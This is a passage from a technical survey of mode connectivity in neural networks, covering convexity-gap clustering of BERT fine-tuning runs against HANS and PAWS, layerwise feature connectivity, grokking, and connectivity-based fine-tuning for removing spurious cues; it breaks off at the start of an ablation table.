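A bent path with nearly constant loss connects a good MNLI run to a bad one, but the loss on HANS peaks along it. Some networks on this path therefore rely on the shortcut more than either end does. Other bent paths show the opposite pattern. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a chain of straight segments between two language models, one trained with the AdamW optimiser and the other with Muon. On text from a source not used in training, the loss along the path fell below the weighted average of the losses at the ends. The two tests differ because HANS penalises one specific shortcut, while the loss on new text measures prediction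 in general.

### The convexity gap

To compare all 100 runs, Juneja and colleagues needed a single number for each pair. The loss barrier can miss a hump, because the loss between two similar runs is often lower than at either end. They therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any segment of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0 \le s \le u \le 1} B\big(\theta(s),\theta(u)\big).$$

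Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. The barrier is 0, because the loss never exceeds the 0.50 at the ends. But between the second and fourth points the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and back, so the convexity gap is 0.10. The gap is never smaller than the barrier, because the whole line is one of the segments.

Their definition of a basin is also stricter than the pairwise one. It requires every weighted average of any number of runs to have a loss at most a small amount *ε* above the same weighted average of their losses. Even when three runs are connected in pairs, the loss can still rise in the middle of the triangle between them. The convexity gap checks only pairs, so a small gap is necessary for such a basin but not sufficient.

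Next, they calculated the gap for every pair of runs and applied spectral clustering, which places each run in a new space so that runs with small gaps lie close together, then divides the runs into groups. They measured a run's position relative to the two clusters as its distance from one cluster centre minus its distance from the other. The clustering used only loss on ordinary validation data and no HANS data.

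### What the clusters have in common

The MNLI runs formed a large cluster and a small one of 12 runs. The table gives the average scores in each cluster for all three tasks. F1 combines the share of true duplicates found with the share of reported duplicates that are correct. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random guessing.

| Task | Test | Score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
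|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Out of distribution | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clusters differ by half a percentage point in ordinary accuracy on MNLI but by 20 points on HANS. The runs in the larger cluster are "generalising" only compared with the others, since they still get 70 per cent of the counterexamples wrong, which is worse than guessing. They also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

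A run's position relative to the clusters had a correlation of 0.67 with its HANS accuracy, accounting for about 45 per cent of the variation. Juneja and colleagues compared this with sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when the weights change very slightly. Sharpness had a correlation of only 0.24 and accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation, although some researchers expect flatter solutions to generalise better. Replacing the convexity gap with the ordinary barrier gave a correlation of 0.49.

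The clusters also differ in the kind of mistake their runs make. Runs that did well on the constituent part of HANS tended to be in the small cluster, although that cluster did worst on the lexical overlap part. Juneja and colleagues conclude that runs in the larger cluster are sensitive to syntax and so can be misled by grammatical units, while runs in the small cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because every hypothesis in the constituent part also consists of words from the premise, and a network that used only lexical overlap would fail there too. Runs in the small cluster must also be using something else, perhaps the presence of words such as "if". The subsequence part of HANS separates the clusters less clearly.

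The results for the other two tasks are weaker. On QQP, cluster position had a correlation of 0.64 with the PAWS score, but the clusters' average scores differed by only 0.012. On CoLA, a single run out of 48 accounted for all the substantial gaps. That run generalised better than the rest, but one unusual run cannot establish that a region of the landscape generalises differently. Juneja and colleagues had also used a different training script for CoLA because it produced larger barriers.

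### Do the clusters reflect strategy or general quality?

The small MNLI cluster may just contain slightly worse networks, which tend to do worse on HANS too. Juneja and colleagues reply that cluster membership separates the runs more clearly on HANS than on ordinary data. The best of the small cluster's 12 runs is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS but only 1.0 below it on MNLI. However, the cluster averages differ by less on HANS (1.9 standard deviations) than on MNLI (2.5). These figures alone are therefore thin evidence that the clusters mainly reflect out-of-distribution behaviour.

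The constituent results are better evidence against the sceptic, because the 12 runs tend to do better on this part of HANS, whereas runs that were simply worse should do worse on every part. The sceptic's case is stronger for QQP, where the clusters differ by 7 standard deviations on ordinary F1 and by 2.4 on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be the right description of the difference. They also point out that they measured ordinary performance on the same validation data they used to form the clusters, so the two are not independent.

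Distance between the weights is a second rival explanation. Grouping the runs by Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two sets of weights, gave clusters about as clear as those from the convexity gap, and these clusters also predicted performance on HANS and PAWS. Being in different basins may make runs end farther apart, or the distance itself may matter and the barrier may be a side effect. Juneja and colleagues found that distance and gap are related differently within clusters than between them, which suggests the gap is more than a measure of distance, although the difference is not sharp. Distance also takes much less computation to measure, since it requires no data.

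### Can a trainer detect a run's cluster early?

Juneja and colleagues examined the QQP runs after 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110 training steps. Runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training went on. Some runs near the boundary moved from the cluster with lower PAWS scores to the other one. Longer training would therefore probably not move runs near the centre of the lower-scoring cluster out of it.

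A trainer might be able to predict a run's final strategy before training ends, but the evidence starts only at the first checkpoint, 44 per cent of the way through. The convexity gap is measured between two runs, so the trainer would need finished runs whose clusters are known, and would have to check that comparing them with an unfinished run is reliable. Given such a collection, measuring the gap takes little compute. Interpolating between all pairs of 100 runs took 114 GPU-hours, or a minute or two per pair, while training one QQP run took about five hours. For MNLI, the gap on training data also predicted HANS accuracy, so the trainer would not need to set aside extra examples.

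A trainer who saw a run heading for the wrong cluster could stop it and start again with a new seed. Since only 12 of the 100 MNLI runs ended in the small cluster, one restart would usually be enough. Stopping every such run would discard some that were about to cross to the other cluster, so it would make sense to stop only those near the centre of the wrong one.

If a diagnostic set exists, though, testing the unfinished run on it is simpler and more direct. Early detection would be most useful when nobody knows which shortcut to test for, but then the trainer doesn't know which cluster is better either. Choosing the larger cluster would have been right for MNLI and wrong for CoLA. The trainer could still use the clusters to pick two runs that probably generalise differently, then search for inputs on which their predictions differ.

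### How much depends on the pretrained model?

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different objective. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among RoBERTa runs fine-tuned on MNLI, and accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS was significantly better than for BERT. The barriers between RoBERTa runs were about as large as those between BERT runs, so the size of a barrier is not enough to show that two runs belong to groups with different strategies.

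The clusters also largely disappeared for BERT when the output layer was trained alone before full fine-tuning. With the rest of the network frozen, the output layer has a single best solution, so all the runs begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. The scores on HANS shifted only slightly.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) uses several copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds to separate the effect of the fine-tuning seed from that of the pretraining seed. Two models fine-tuned on MNLI from the same copy gave the same answer on 88 per cent of the HANS counterexamples, compared with 82 per cent for models from different copies.

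In a more artificial setting, the pretraining seed mattered far more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities. They fine-tuned the models to compute angles between cities within either of two parts of the world, then tested them on angles that combined both parts. Accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other. They also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each with different data orders. The order made little difference to models that generalised well or badly, but it mattered for those in between. BERT may be a similar intermediate case on HANS. Its pretrained weights may allow either strategy, while RoBERTa's may make one more likely. Nobody has tested this explanation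 directly.

### Evidence from larger models

The BERT model in these experiments has about 110 million weights. Few comparable tests on larger language models appeared from 2024 to 2026, and none seems to combine many fine-tuning seeds, loss-barrier measurements and a diagnostic set, as these experiments did.

Seeds still affect fine-tuning results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.8 in accuracy across five seeds on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. This is a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. These figures cover only ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether the seeds differ in their use of shortcuts.

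Larger models may also differ less from seed to seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions diverged during pretraining, and only those of the larger models grew more alike again late in pretraining. If fine-tuning seeds behave similarly, the BERT results would overstate the problem for current models.

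The closest recent test on a text classifier comes from Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*. They fine-tuned a model with 421 million weights that chooses among options, each with a name and a written description. Two runs with different seeds each reached 92.6 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell only to 91.9 per cent at the lowest point on the line between their weights, yet the two runs disagreed on 8.3 per cent of decisions. The model at the midpoint disagreed with each run on 4 to 5 per cent of decisions.

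One of their other tests resembles HANS. It attaches the option names to the wrong descriptions, so a model that relies on the names answers wrongly. Two runs of the plain recipe, one from the pair above, scored 37 and 45 per cent on it, while a model trained on examples with altered names scored 82 per cent. Khan and colleagues found no clear dip in general accuracy on the line between that model and a plain run. Two fine-tuned models can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut without an accuracy barrier between them. There could still be a loss barrier, since loss can rise while accuracy stays level.

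Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested 18 language models with up to 27 billion weights. They interpolated between small adapters rather than full sets of weights. Each adapter adds one fixed vector to the activity in each layer, to make the model answer in French, for example, or in bullet points. The two adapters in each pair were trained for the same behaviour with different seeds. Over 369 lines between adapters, a median of 100 per cent of the trained behaviour remained at the weakest point, even when the two adapters pointed in quite different directions. Interpolating towards a random vector of the same length removed the behaviour. Because each pair shared a trained behaviour, the experiment could not show whether there would be a barrier between runs that had learned different shortcuts.

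## What changes inside the network from one solution to another?

Researchers use barriers and diagnostic sets to compare networks' outputs, but two networks can reach the same answers by different internal steps. Researchers have therefore also examined the activations (the outputs of the hidden units) and weight matrices of connected networks. Their results are relevant to an assumption behind many attempts to steer generalisation, that networks in the same region of the loss landscape solve the task in the same way.

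### Activations on the line between two networks

When one mixes the weights of two linearly connected networks, their activations mix in nearly the same proportion. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, call this property layerwise linear feature connectivity. Let $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ of the network with weights $\theta$. The property holds if, for every layer and every point $t$ on the straight path, there is a positive number $c$ such that

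$$c\, f^{(\ell)}(\theta(t)) = (1-t)\, f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + t\, f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

Apart from the scaling factor $c$, averaging the weights then has the same effect as running both networks and averaging their activations. This is surprising because the layers are nonlinear.

Zhou and colleagues obtained connected pairs of image classifiers either by splitting one network into two copies after a few epochs (passes through the training data) or by training two networks separately and reordering the units of one. For each test image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 1 in nearly every layer at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the line. It was much lower for pairs that were not linearly connected.

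The similarity between the two original networks was clearly below 1, so the result does not mean that connected networks have the same activations. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless cites it as evidence that linearly connected networks have similar features in every layer. The linear model of shape and cue is a counterexample. Its output along the line is $(1-t)s + tc$ for every input, which satisfies the equation exactly, although one end uses only the shape and the other only the cue. Zhou and colleagues also measured activations only on ordinary test images, which cannot show whether a network relies on a spurious cue.

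If the property holds in the output layer and each network misclassifies at most a share $\epsilon$ of the examples, the interpolated network misclassifies at most $2\epsilon$. This is because whenever both networks give the correct class the highest score, any weighted average of their scores does too. Layerwise connectivity therefore implies a low error along the line between the networks. The converse, that linearly connected networks have this property, is an experimental finding.

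### Why the activations mix

Zhou and colleagues prove that two conditions together are sufficient in relu networks. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the activations that enter a layer in the two networks, and let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the layer's weight matrices. If the activations below this layer already mix perfectly, the interpolated layer computes

$$(1-t)^2 W_A H_A + t(1-t)\big(W_A H_B + W_B H_A\big) + t^2 W_B H_B.$$

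The middle term applies each network's weights to the other network's activations. The first condition, commutativity, requires that swapping the activations leave the sum unchanged, so that $W_A H_B + W_B H_A = W_A H_A + W_B H_B$. The expression then reduces to the required mixture, $(1-t)W_A H_A + t W_B H_B$.

The second condition is that applying relu to a mixture of the two networks' inputs must give the same mixture of their outputs. This holds for a unit when its inputs in the two networks do not have opposite signs. If the inputs are 2 and −2, their average is 0 and relu returns 0, but the average of the two separate outputs is 1. Each unit must therefore be active in both networks or inactive in both. Lubana and colleagues used the same matching pattern of active units in their proof for one hidden layer. Both conditions held approximately in the connected pairs that Zhou and colleagues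 tested.

Commutativity can also be written as $(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B) = 0$, which helps explain why permutation alignment works. Weight matching makes the first factor small, and a related method that matches activations makes the second small. Neither factor has to be zero as long as the weight difference maps the activation difference to zero, so two networks with quite different activations can still mix well. All these experiments used image classifiers, and the reordered ResNets were 32 times the usual width.

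### Which layers cause a barrier?

Adilova and colleagues looked for the source of the barrier between two trained networks by averaging one layer at a time. They replaced that layer's weights in one network with the average of the layer's weights in both, and left the other layers alone. In ResNet-18 classifiers without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10, averaging the whole networks produced a barrier but averaging any single layer did not, even when the two networks had different starting weights or different training data.

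They then averaged more and more layers, starting from either the input or the output. The barrier appeared when they included the middle layers, but not when they averaged only the first or last ones. When the networks had different starting weights, training with a low learning rate left the layers near the input no longer connected.

Language models followed the single-layer pattern less closely. In a small 12-layer GPT-like model, averaging most layers one at a time gave no barrier, but averaging some early layers did when the starting weights differed and the learning rate was small. When the last layer shared its weights with the first, averaging the last layer alone gave a barrier as large as averaging the whole network.

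Adilova and colleagues also give a proof for networks without activation functions. With every other layer fixed, the output depends linearly on one layer's weights. The squared error is therefore convex along the straight path from the first network's weights for that layer to the second's, so it never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. However, one end is a hybrid, the first network with one layer taken from the second, and the proof does not guarantee that this hybrid has a low loss.

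The network *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x* has solutions (*w*₁, *w*₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Starting from the first solution and averaging only the second layer gives an output of 0.55 at *x* = 1 and a squared error of 0.2. Averaging only the first layer gives an output of 5.5 and an error of about 20, roughly five times the error from averaging both. The theorem holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why single layers rarely cause a barrier in trained networks.

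Depth itself can contribute to a barrier. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) compares pairs of linear classifiers trained from the same initial weights. With one layer, the rise in error between them was at most 0.05 percentage points. With eight layers, the rise was about 68 to 74 points under some optimiser settings and almost zero under another. An eight-layer linear network can still compute only a linear function of its input, so the extra layers did not let it learn more complex features.

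Knowing which layers cause a barrier does not show where the knowledge of two networks differs. Adilova and colleagues tested this in federated learning, in which several parties train copies of a network on their own data and then average the copies. Some methods average only the layers thought to contain shared knowledge. Averaging only the layers that caused barriers gave about the same results as averaging only the other layers.

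### What connected networks share in their weights

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, looked for similarities in the weight matrices themselves. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each term measures how strongly the pattern $v_j$ is present in the layer's input, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_j$, and adds that amount of the pattern $u_j$ to the layer's output. The patterns are called singular vectors, and those with the largest singular values usually have the most effect.

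Yunis tracked these terms while training an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. The largest singular values grew fastest, and their vectors settled into stable directions early. Removing the smaller half of the terms from every matrix except the final layer's hardly changed the loss.

Yunis split runs into two branches at different points in training. Branches that split late enough to be linearly connected shared little besides a few top singular vectors. Branches that trained differently before the split, but saw the data in the same order after it, had a loss barrier between them and did not share these vectors. This suggests that shared early training fixes the main directions of the weights, while the rest can still move far apart.

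Networks without shared early training usually have their hidden units in different orders, so their singular vectors would differ even if the networks had learned the same features. A better test would align the units before comparing the vectors.

Connected networks can still give different answers. Yunis trained many branches from a common start, more than 300 for one small image classifier, and tested random weighted averages of their parameters. When the branches split late enough, these averages had lower training loss than the branches, so the whole group was connected, not just pairs. Yet in classifiers that did not fit the training data perfectly, the share of examples that every branch classified correctly was well below the accuracy of a typical branch.

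That measure exaggerates the difference between any two branches. If ten networks are each 90 per cent accurate and make independent mistakes, all ten are correct on only 35 per cent of examples. The mistakes may also be due to chance rather than different features. Still, the result shows that networks in a connected region do not all compute the same function.

### Several features in one network

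Yunis also used singular vectors to make networks learn features they would otherwise miss. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class. Ordinary training relied on the digit, which is simpler. Yunis instead trained in rounds, removing from each update the main singular directions found in earlier rounds. Swapping the digits or the photographs between classes showed that networks from late rounds relied heavily on the photograph. The method stopped working when it treated each weight matrix as one long list of numbers, so it needed the matrix structure.

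The benefit did not extend to more practical tests. Yunis combined networks from different rounds into an ensemble and trained a simple classifier on their activations. This classifier did no better on out-of-distribution images than one trained on an ensemble of ordinary runs. Training the ensemble's members to have dissimilar activations did help on images, but for language models, neither this method nor three others that encouraged different predictions clearly improved results on out-of-distribution text.

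A single network can also use two strategies at once. In one small experiment, alignment researchers blended handwritten digits with random patterns that had the same labels. A network trained on the blends reached about 95 per cent accuracy on them and more than 50 per cent on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The researchers then looked for a change to the weights that would disable one strategy and preserve the other:

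$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^{\top}V)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is a direction in weight space along which the loss on patterns curves upwards steeply, and the rows of $V$ are the steepest such directions for digits. The expression in brackets removes the part of $v$ that would most affect digit recognition, and $t$ sets the size of the change. Moving the weights this way raised the loss on patterns far more than the loss on digits, and swapping the two tasks had the opposite effect. But the researchers needed a separate dataset for each strategy. They also used a version of the network with extra training on each dataset, which may have made the strategies easier to separate.

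### Does each basin hold one algorithm?

Grokking is a useful test case because a single training run moves from one algorithm to another. Researchers at OpenAI first reported it in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 97). The network soon gets all its training examples right, but it gets new ones right only after much more training. One could picture it first entering a basin of solutions that memorise the data and later following a path to another basin, where the solutions use the general rule.

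The essay *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* disputes this picture. It draws on work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out from a trained network's weights how it does modular addition. The network represents numbers as angles on circles and combines the angles. The general circuit that does this begins to form almost at the start of training, while memorisation still determines the network's answers.

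A simple example shows how the general circuit can grow without affecting test accuracy. Suppose memorisation raises the correct answer's score by 5 on training examples, but gives a wrong answer a lead of 3 on new examples. The general circuit raises the correct answer's score by *g* on both. The network gets every new example wrong until *g* passes 3, and then gets them all right. Increasing *g* lowers the training loss a little throughout, so the gradient favours the general circuit from the beginning.

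The essay concludes that the visible shape of the loss landscape mostly reflects the algorithm that currently affects the output most. Widening the basin of a desirable algorithm might therefore fail to stop another algorithm from developing. The essay leaves open whether this applies beyond grokking, since the networks in those experiments have far more capacity than their task needs.

One commenter replied that the network enters the general algorithm's basin only when grokking is complete. On this view, each new piece of circuitry creates a different algorithm and moves the network into a different basin, so a training run passes through dozens of basins. This preserves the link between basins and algorithms only by defining a basin as a set of weights that implement the same algorithm, which means that loss measurements alone cannot identify a basin's boundaries.

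Another commenter questioned Lubana and colleagues' proof that low-loss curves can join networks with different features. The proof relies on a theorem by Simsek and colleagues, which assumes that the smallest network able to fit the data has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its hidden units. Under that assumption, there are no different solutions to connect. The commenter thinks a theorem by Quynh Nguyen fills the gap, but that theorem requires a layer with two hidden units for every training example, or 100,000 units for CIFAR-10. The curves that Lubana and colleagues found by experiment do not depend on either theorem.

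### Grokking as a mismatch between regions

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, explain the delay by comparing two regions of weight space. For a dataset *D*, the low-loss region contains every setting of the weights with a loss below a chosen threshold:

$$S(D) = \{\theta : L(\theta; D) \le L_{\max}\}.$$

A network that has only memorised lies in the region for the training data but outside the region for the validation data (examples held back for testing), while a network that has learned the general rule lies in both. In this account, grokking occurs when training enters the training region first and the validation region later. The architecture and the data determine the regions, while settings such as the learning rate affect the route training takes.

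In the main example, a two-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from a random half of the 9,409 possible input pairs. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent at around epoch 1,000, but the training loss kept falling, from about 0.002 to 0.0002, as validation accuracy approached 99 per cent. Apart from brief spikes in the loss, the rest of the run was therefore a low-loss path from a network that memorised to one that generalised. Both kinds of solution can lie in the same connected region of low training loss, as long as the path may bend. Neither this account nor the essay tests whether the straight line between the two solutions has a barrier.

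Tian and colleagues then changed only how they divided the data. They put each pair of equal sums, *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, in the same half, either training or validation. Over ten seeds, validation accuracy stayed low and grokking did not occur. Grokking returned when they kept only 60 per cent of the pairs together, but not at 70 per cent.

The number of different sums in the training data explains much of this result. A random half of the examples includes about 75 per cent of sums in at least one order, compared with 50 per cent when both orders are kept together. In experiments that varied either the size of the training set or the share of pairs kept together, grokking began when the training data included roughly 64 to 70 per cent of sums.

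But this threshold is not fixed. Yunis observed grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the examples, which gives about 51 per cent coverage for a random split. That run used strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and without it the network did not grok before training ended. Tian and colleagues used no weight decay in their split experiment, so the absence of grokking may be due to the training settings as well as the data.

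Tian and colleagues tested whether more data bring the two regions together by training networks to compute *x* to the power *y* modulo 1,997 over increasingly large ranges of *x* and *y*. For each range, they varied the learning rate and weight decay. As the ranges grew, runs that only memorised became rarer and eventually disappeared, while runs that generalised without a delay became more common. This fits their account, but runs that failed to learn even the training data also became common. No run grokked until they made the task easier by changing the modulus to 997. They call these counts an indirect probe, because measuring the volume of a region in so many dimensions is infeasible.

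Part of their conclusion is true by definition. A grokking network fits the training data before the validation data, so at some point it must be inside the region that fits the training data and outside the region that fits the validation data. The stronger claim is that the data and architecture determine whether this can happen, and that no training settings can produce grokking if the two regions match. The experiments support a large role for the data but do not measure the regions directly.

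The two accounts of grokking are compatible because the essay describes circuits growing inside the network, while Tian and colleagues describe which datasets the network fits. Tian and colleagues found some of the wave patterns associated with the general circuit in runs that never grokked, though the patterns were weaker than in a network that had grokked. They regard these patterns as a misleading sign of progress, but the patterns could also come from a general circuit that is too weak to affect the answers, as the essay's argument would suggest.

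### Evidence from inspection and from behaviour

Modular addition is the only case here in which researchers identified the algorithm by inspecting the network. The claim that two algorithms grow side by side rests on that work. Yunis came close to inspecting features directly in the digit-and-photograph experiment, by displaying the first layer's singular vectors as images. The vectors looked like digit detectors in early rounds and showed finer details of the digits in later ones. The finding that connected networks share top singular vectors is less direct evidence, because it comes from comparing weights without identifying what they detect.

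Zhou and colleagues measured activations, but not which properties of an image caused them. Adilova and colleagues' layer-wise barriers and Tian and colleagues' low-loss regions depend only on loss and accuracy, so they cannot show which algorithm a network uses. An experimenter could measure activations on counterfactual test sets to learn whether features change along a straight path.

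## Can fine-tuning move a network off an unwanted feature?

Fine-tuning a network on data without a spurious cue often fails to stop the network from relying on that cue. The fine-tuned network can classify clean data well and still follow the cue whenever it reappears. Lubana and colleagues studied when this happens in image classifiers with planted cues and designed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) to prevent it. CBFT creates a loss barrier between the fine-tuned network and the original one, and penalises the cue's effect on the network's activations. It worked well on CIFAR-10 but only partly on CIFAR-100.

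### Why clean data can leave a cue in place

The linear model of shape and cue shows one cause of the failure. It predicts the label $y$ from the sign of the score $f = w_s s + w_c c$, where $c$ is 0 in images without the cue. The loss on one example, $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, is close to 0 when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude.

Suppose training has produced the weights $(w_s, w_c) = (1, 3)$, so the cue counts three times as much as the shape. Fine-tuning on images without the cue changes $w_s$ but not $w_c$, because the gradient with respect to $w_c$ is proportional to $c$, which is 0 in every image. When $w_s$ reaches 2, the loss on these images has fallen from 0.31 to 0.13. But the model still misclassifies an image whose cue points to the wrong class, because the cue contributes 3 towards that class and the shape contributes only 2 towards the right one. The loss on images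 with a correct cue falls steadily along the line from (1, 3) to (2, 3), so there is no barrier between the old and new weights.

More training would eventually raise $w_s$ above 3, and the shape would then outweigh the cue. At the same learning rate, reaching 3 takes about 3.4 times as many steps as reaching 2, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. A higher learning rate reaches 3 in fewer steps. The cue's weight would still be 3, however, so a wrong cue would still raise the loss. In deep networks, the same units can respond to both features, but clean images still give no direct information about how the network should respond to the cue.

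### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 classifiers on their planted-cue datasets, varying the share of training images with the cue. They then fine-tuned each network for 100 epochs on the original images, which had no cues, trying several initial learning rates and cutting the rate tenfold after epochs 40 and 80. They measured accuracy along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned networks, both on images with cues and on the counterfactual test sets.

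With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original one on images with cues. The two networks also responded similarly to the counterfactual images, so fine-tuning had not removed the reliance on the cue. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer relied on the cue. This held for both architectures and all three datasets. The networks were fine-tuned on the original image collections, not a small clean sample, so a shortage of clean data cannot explain why the reliance survived.

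When every training image had the cue, however, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and changed how the network responded to counterfactual images. If only some training images have the cue, the network must also learn to use the picture, and it can keep using what it learned when the cue disappears. Lubana and colleagues argue that if every image has the cue, fine-tuning must change the network's features, because none of them work on clean images.

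*A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an early abstract of the work, makes the stronger claim that naive fine-tuning cannot make a network invariant to the cue. The argument is that naive fine-tuning yields linearly connected solutions, and that such solutions are mechanistically similar. The second premise is false in general, since the linear model has connected solutions that use different features. The experiments support only the narrower claim that the connected solutions reached in these runs still relied on the cue.

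It is also unclear whether the barrier has anything to do with losing the cue. A large learning rate moves the weights farther, and that alone may create a barrier. One could test this by fine-tuning at a large rate on images that still have the cue. If a barrier appeared while the network still used the cue, the barrier would be a side effect of the distance between the weights.

Large learning rates can also reduce accuracy when clean data are scarce. Lubana and colleagues found in a later experiment with only 2,500 clean images that a large rate made networks mostly invariant to the cue but often left them with "rather poor" accuracy on clean images. They explain that such a large rate destroys most of what the network had learned, so fine-tuning becomes much like training from scratch. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the 2,500 images reached 47.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and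 16.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning at a medium rate gave 75.7 and 44.4 per cent when 60 per cent of the original training images had the cue. Their tables omit the large-rate results, so readers cannot check how much accuracy was lost or whether a rate between medium and large would have been a good compromise.

### The three terms of CBFT

CBFT starts from the original solution, $\theta_0$, and uses two sets of labelled data. $D_{\text{cue}}$ is the original training data, in which the cue predicts the label, and $D_{\text{clean}}$ is a small set without the cue. The method minimises

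$$L_{\text{CBFT}} = L(\theta; D_{\text{clean}}) + L_B + \frac{1}{K} L_I,$$

where *K* is the number of classes.

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on clean data. For each image, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. This term keeps the network accurate without the cue.

The barrier loss, $L_B$, raises the loss on the straight line back to the original solution:

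$$L_B = \mathbb{E}_t \,\Big|\, 1 - L\big((1-t)\,\theta + t\,\theta_0;\; D_{\text{cue}}\big) \Big|.$$

Each step draws a random *t*, mixes the current weights with the original ones in that proportion, and measures the mixed network's loss on images from the original training data. The term uses the absolute difference between this loss and 1, so it pushes the loss towards 1 from above as well as from below. Lubana and colleagues describe the 1 as an upper bound, needed because cross-entropy can grow without limit, but it works as a target. A loss of 1 means the mixed network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.37 on a typical image.

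Fine-tuning updates only the current weights and keeps the original ones fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the current weights is $(1-t)$ times the gradient at the mixed network. The algorithm therefore alternates between separate steps for the barrier loss and the invariance loss.

The invariance loss, $L_I$, compares activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output layer. Let $\bar r_k(\theta; D)$ be the average of these activations over the images of class *k* in dataset *D*. Then

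$$L_I = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \bar r_k(\theta; D_{\text{cue}}) - \bar r_k(\theta; D_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2.$$

If the cue shifts the activations for boats in a consistent direction, the average activations for boats will differ between the two datasets, and this term penalises the difference. Because it compares averages, it does not need the same photograph with and without the cue. However, the averages can match even when the cue still changes the activations for individual images, if those changes cancel out.

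If the score is the linear model's only activation and every original training image contains the cue, the positive class's average score is $w_s + w_c$ on the original data and $w_s$ on the clean data, so the squared difference is $w_c^2$. The invariance loss therefore gives the cue's weight a gradient towards zero. Clean data alone cannot do this, because the score on clean images does not depend on $w_c$.

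### Does the barrier loss need the barrier?

Unlike the loss barrier, $L_B$ uses the mixed network's loss without comparing it to the losses at the ends. At *t* = 0 the mixed network is the new network, so $L_B$ directly penalises the new network for a very low loss on images with the cue.

Lubana and colleagues often draw values of *t* near this end. They sample *t* from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, truncated at 0 and 1. They chose this distribution to put the barrier near the middle of the line, but it is so wide that values near the ends are 61 per cent as likely as those at the centre. About 22 per cent of draws fall in the quarter of the line nearest the new network, where the factor $(1-t)$ is also largest.

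Their results suggest that this direct penalty matters. They tested CBFT on three datasets, each with four different proportions of cue images. Across these 12 combinations, its accuracy without the cue ranged from 28.5 to 74.1 per cent, but its accuracy with a correct cue stayed between 64.9 and 72.9 per cent. This narrow range would be expected if the target loss of 1 largely determined performance on images with the cue.

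Penalising a low loss can also make a network use the cue in reverse. In the linear model with a shape weight of 2, the loss on images with a correct cue reaches 1 only when the cue's weight falls to about −2.5. A correct cue then lowers the score of the right class, and the model gets every such image wrong. This model's loss is convex, so no barrier is possible, and the only way to reduce $L_B$ is to make the new solution worse on these images.

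In a deep network, the loss can have a real barrier along the line to the original solution, but Lubana and colleagues' results tables give only accuracies, not the size of the barriers that CBFT produced. A useful control would apply the target loss of 1 only to the new network, without building mixed networks. If this worked equally well, the line would be unnecessary.

### What each term does alone

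Lubana and colleagues removed the barrier loss and the invariance loss in turn. The table shows ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on four test sets when 60 per cent of the original training images had the cue. A network that relies on the picture alone should score near chance only when the picture is random. Chance is 1 per cent for CIFAR-100 and 10 per cent for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Method | Without cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image |
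|---|---|---|---|---|---|
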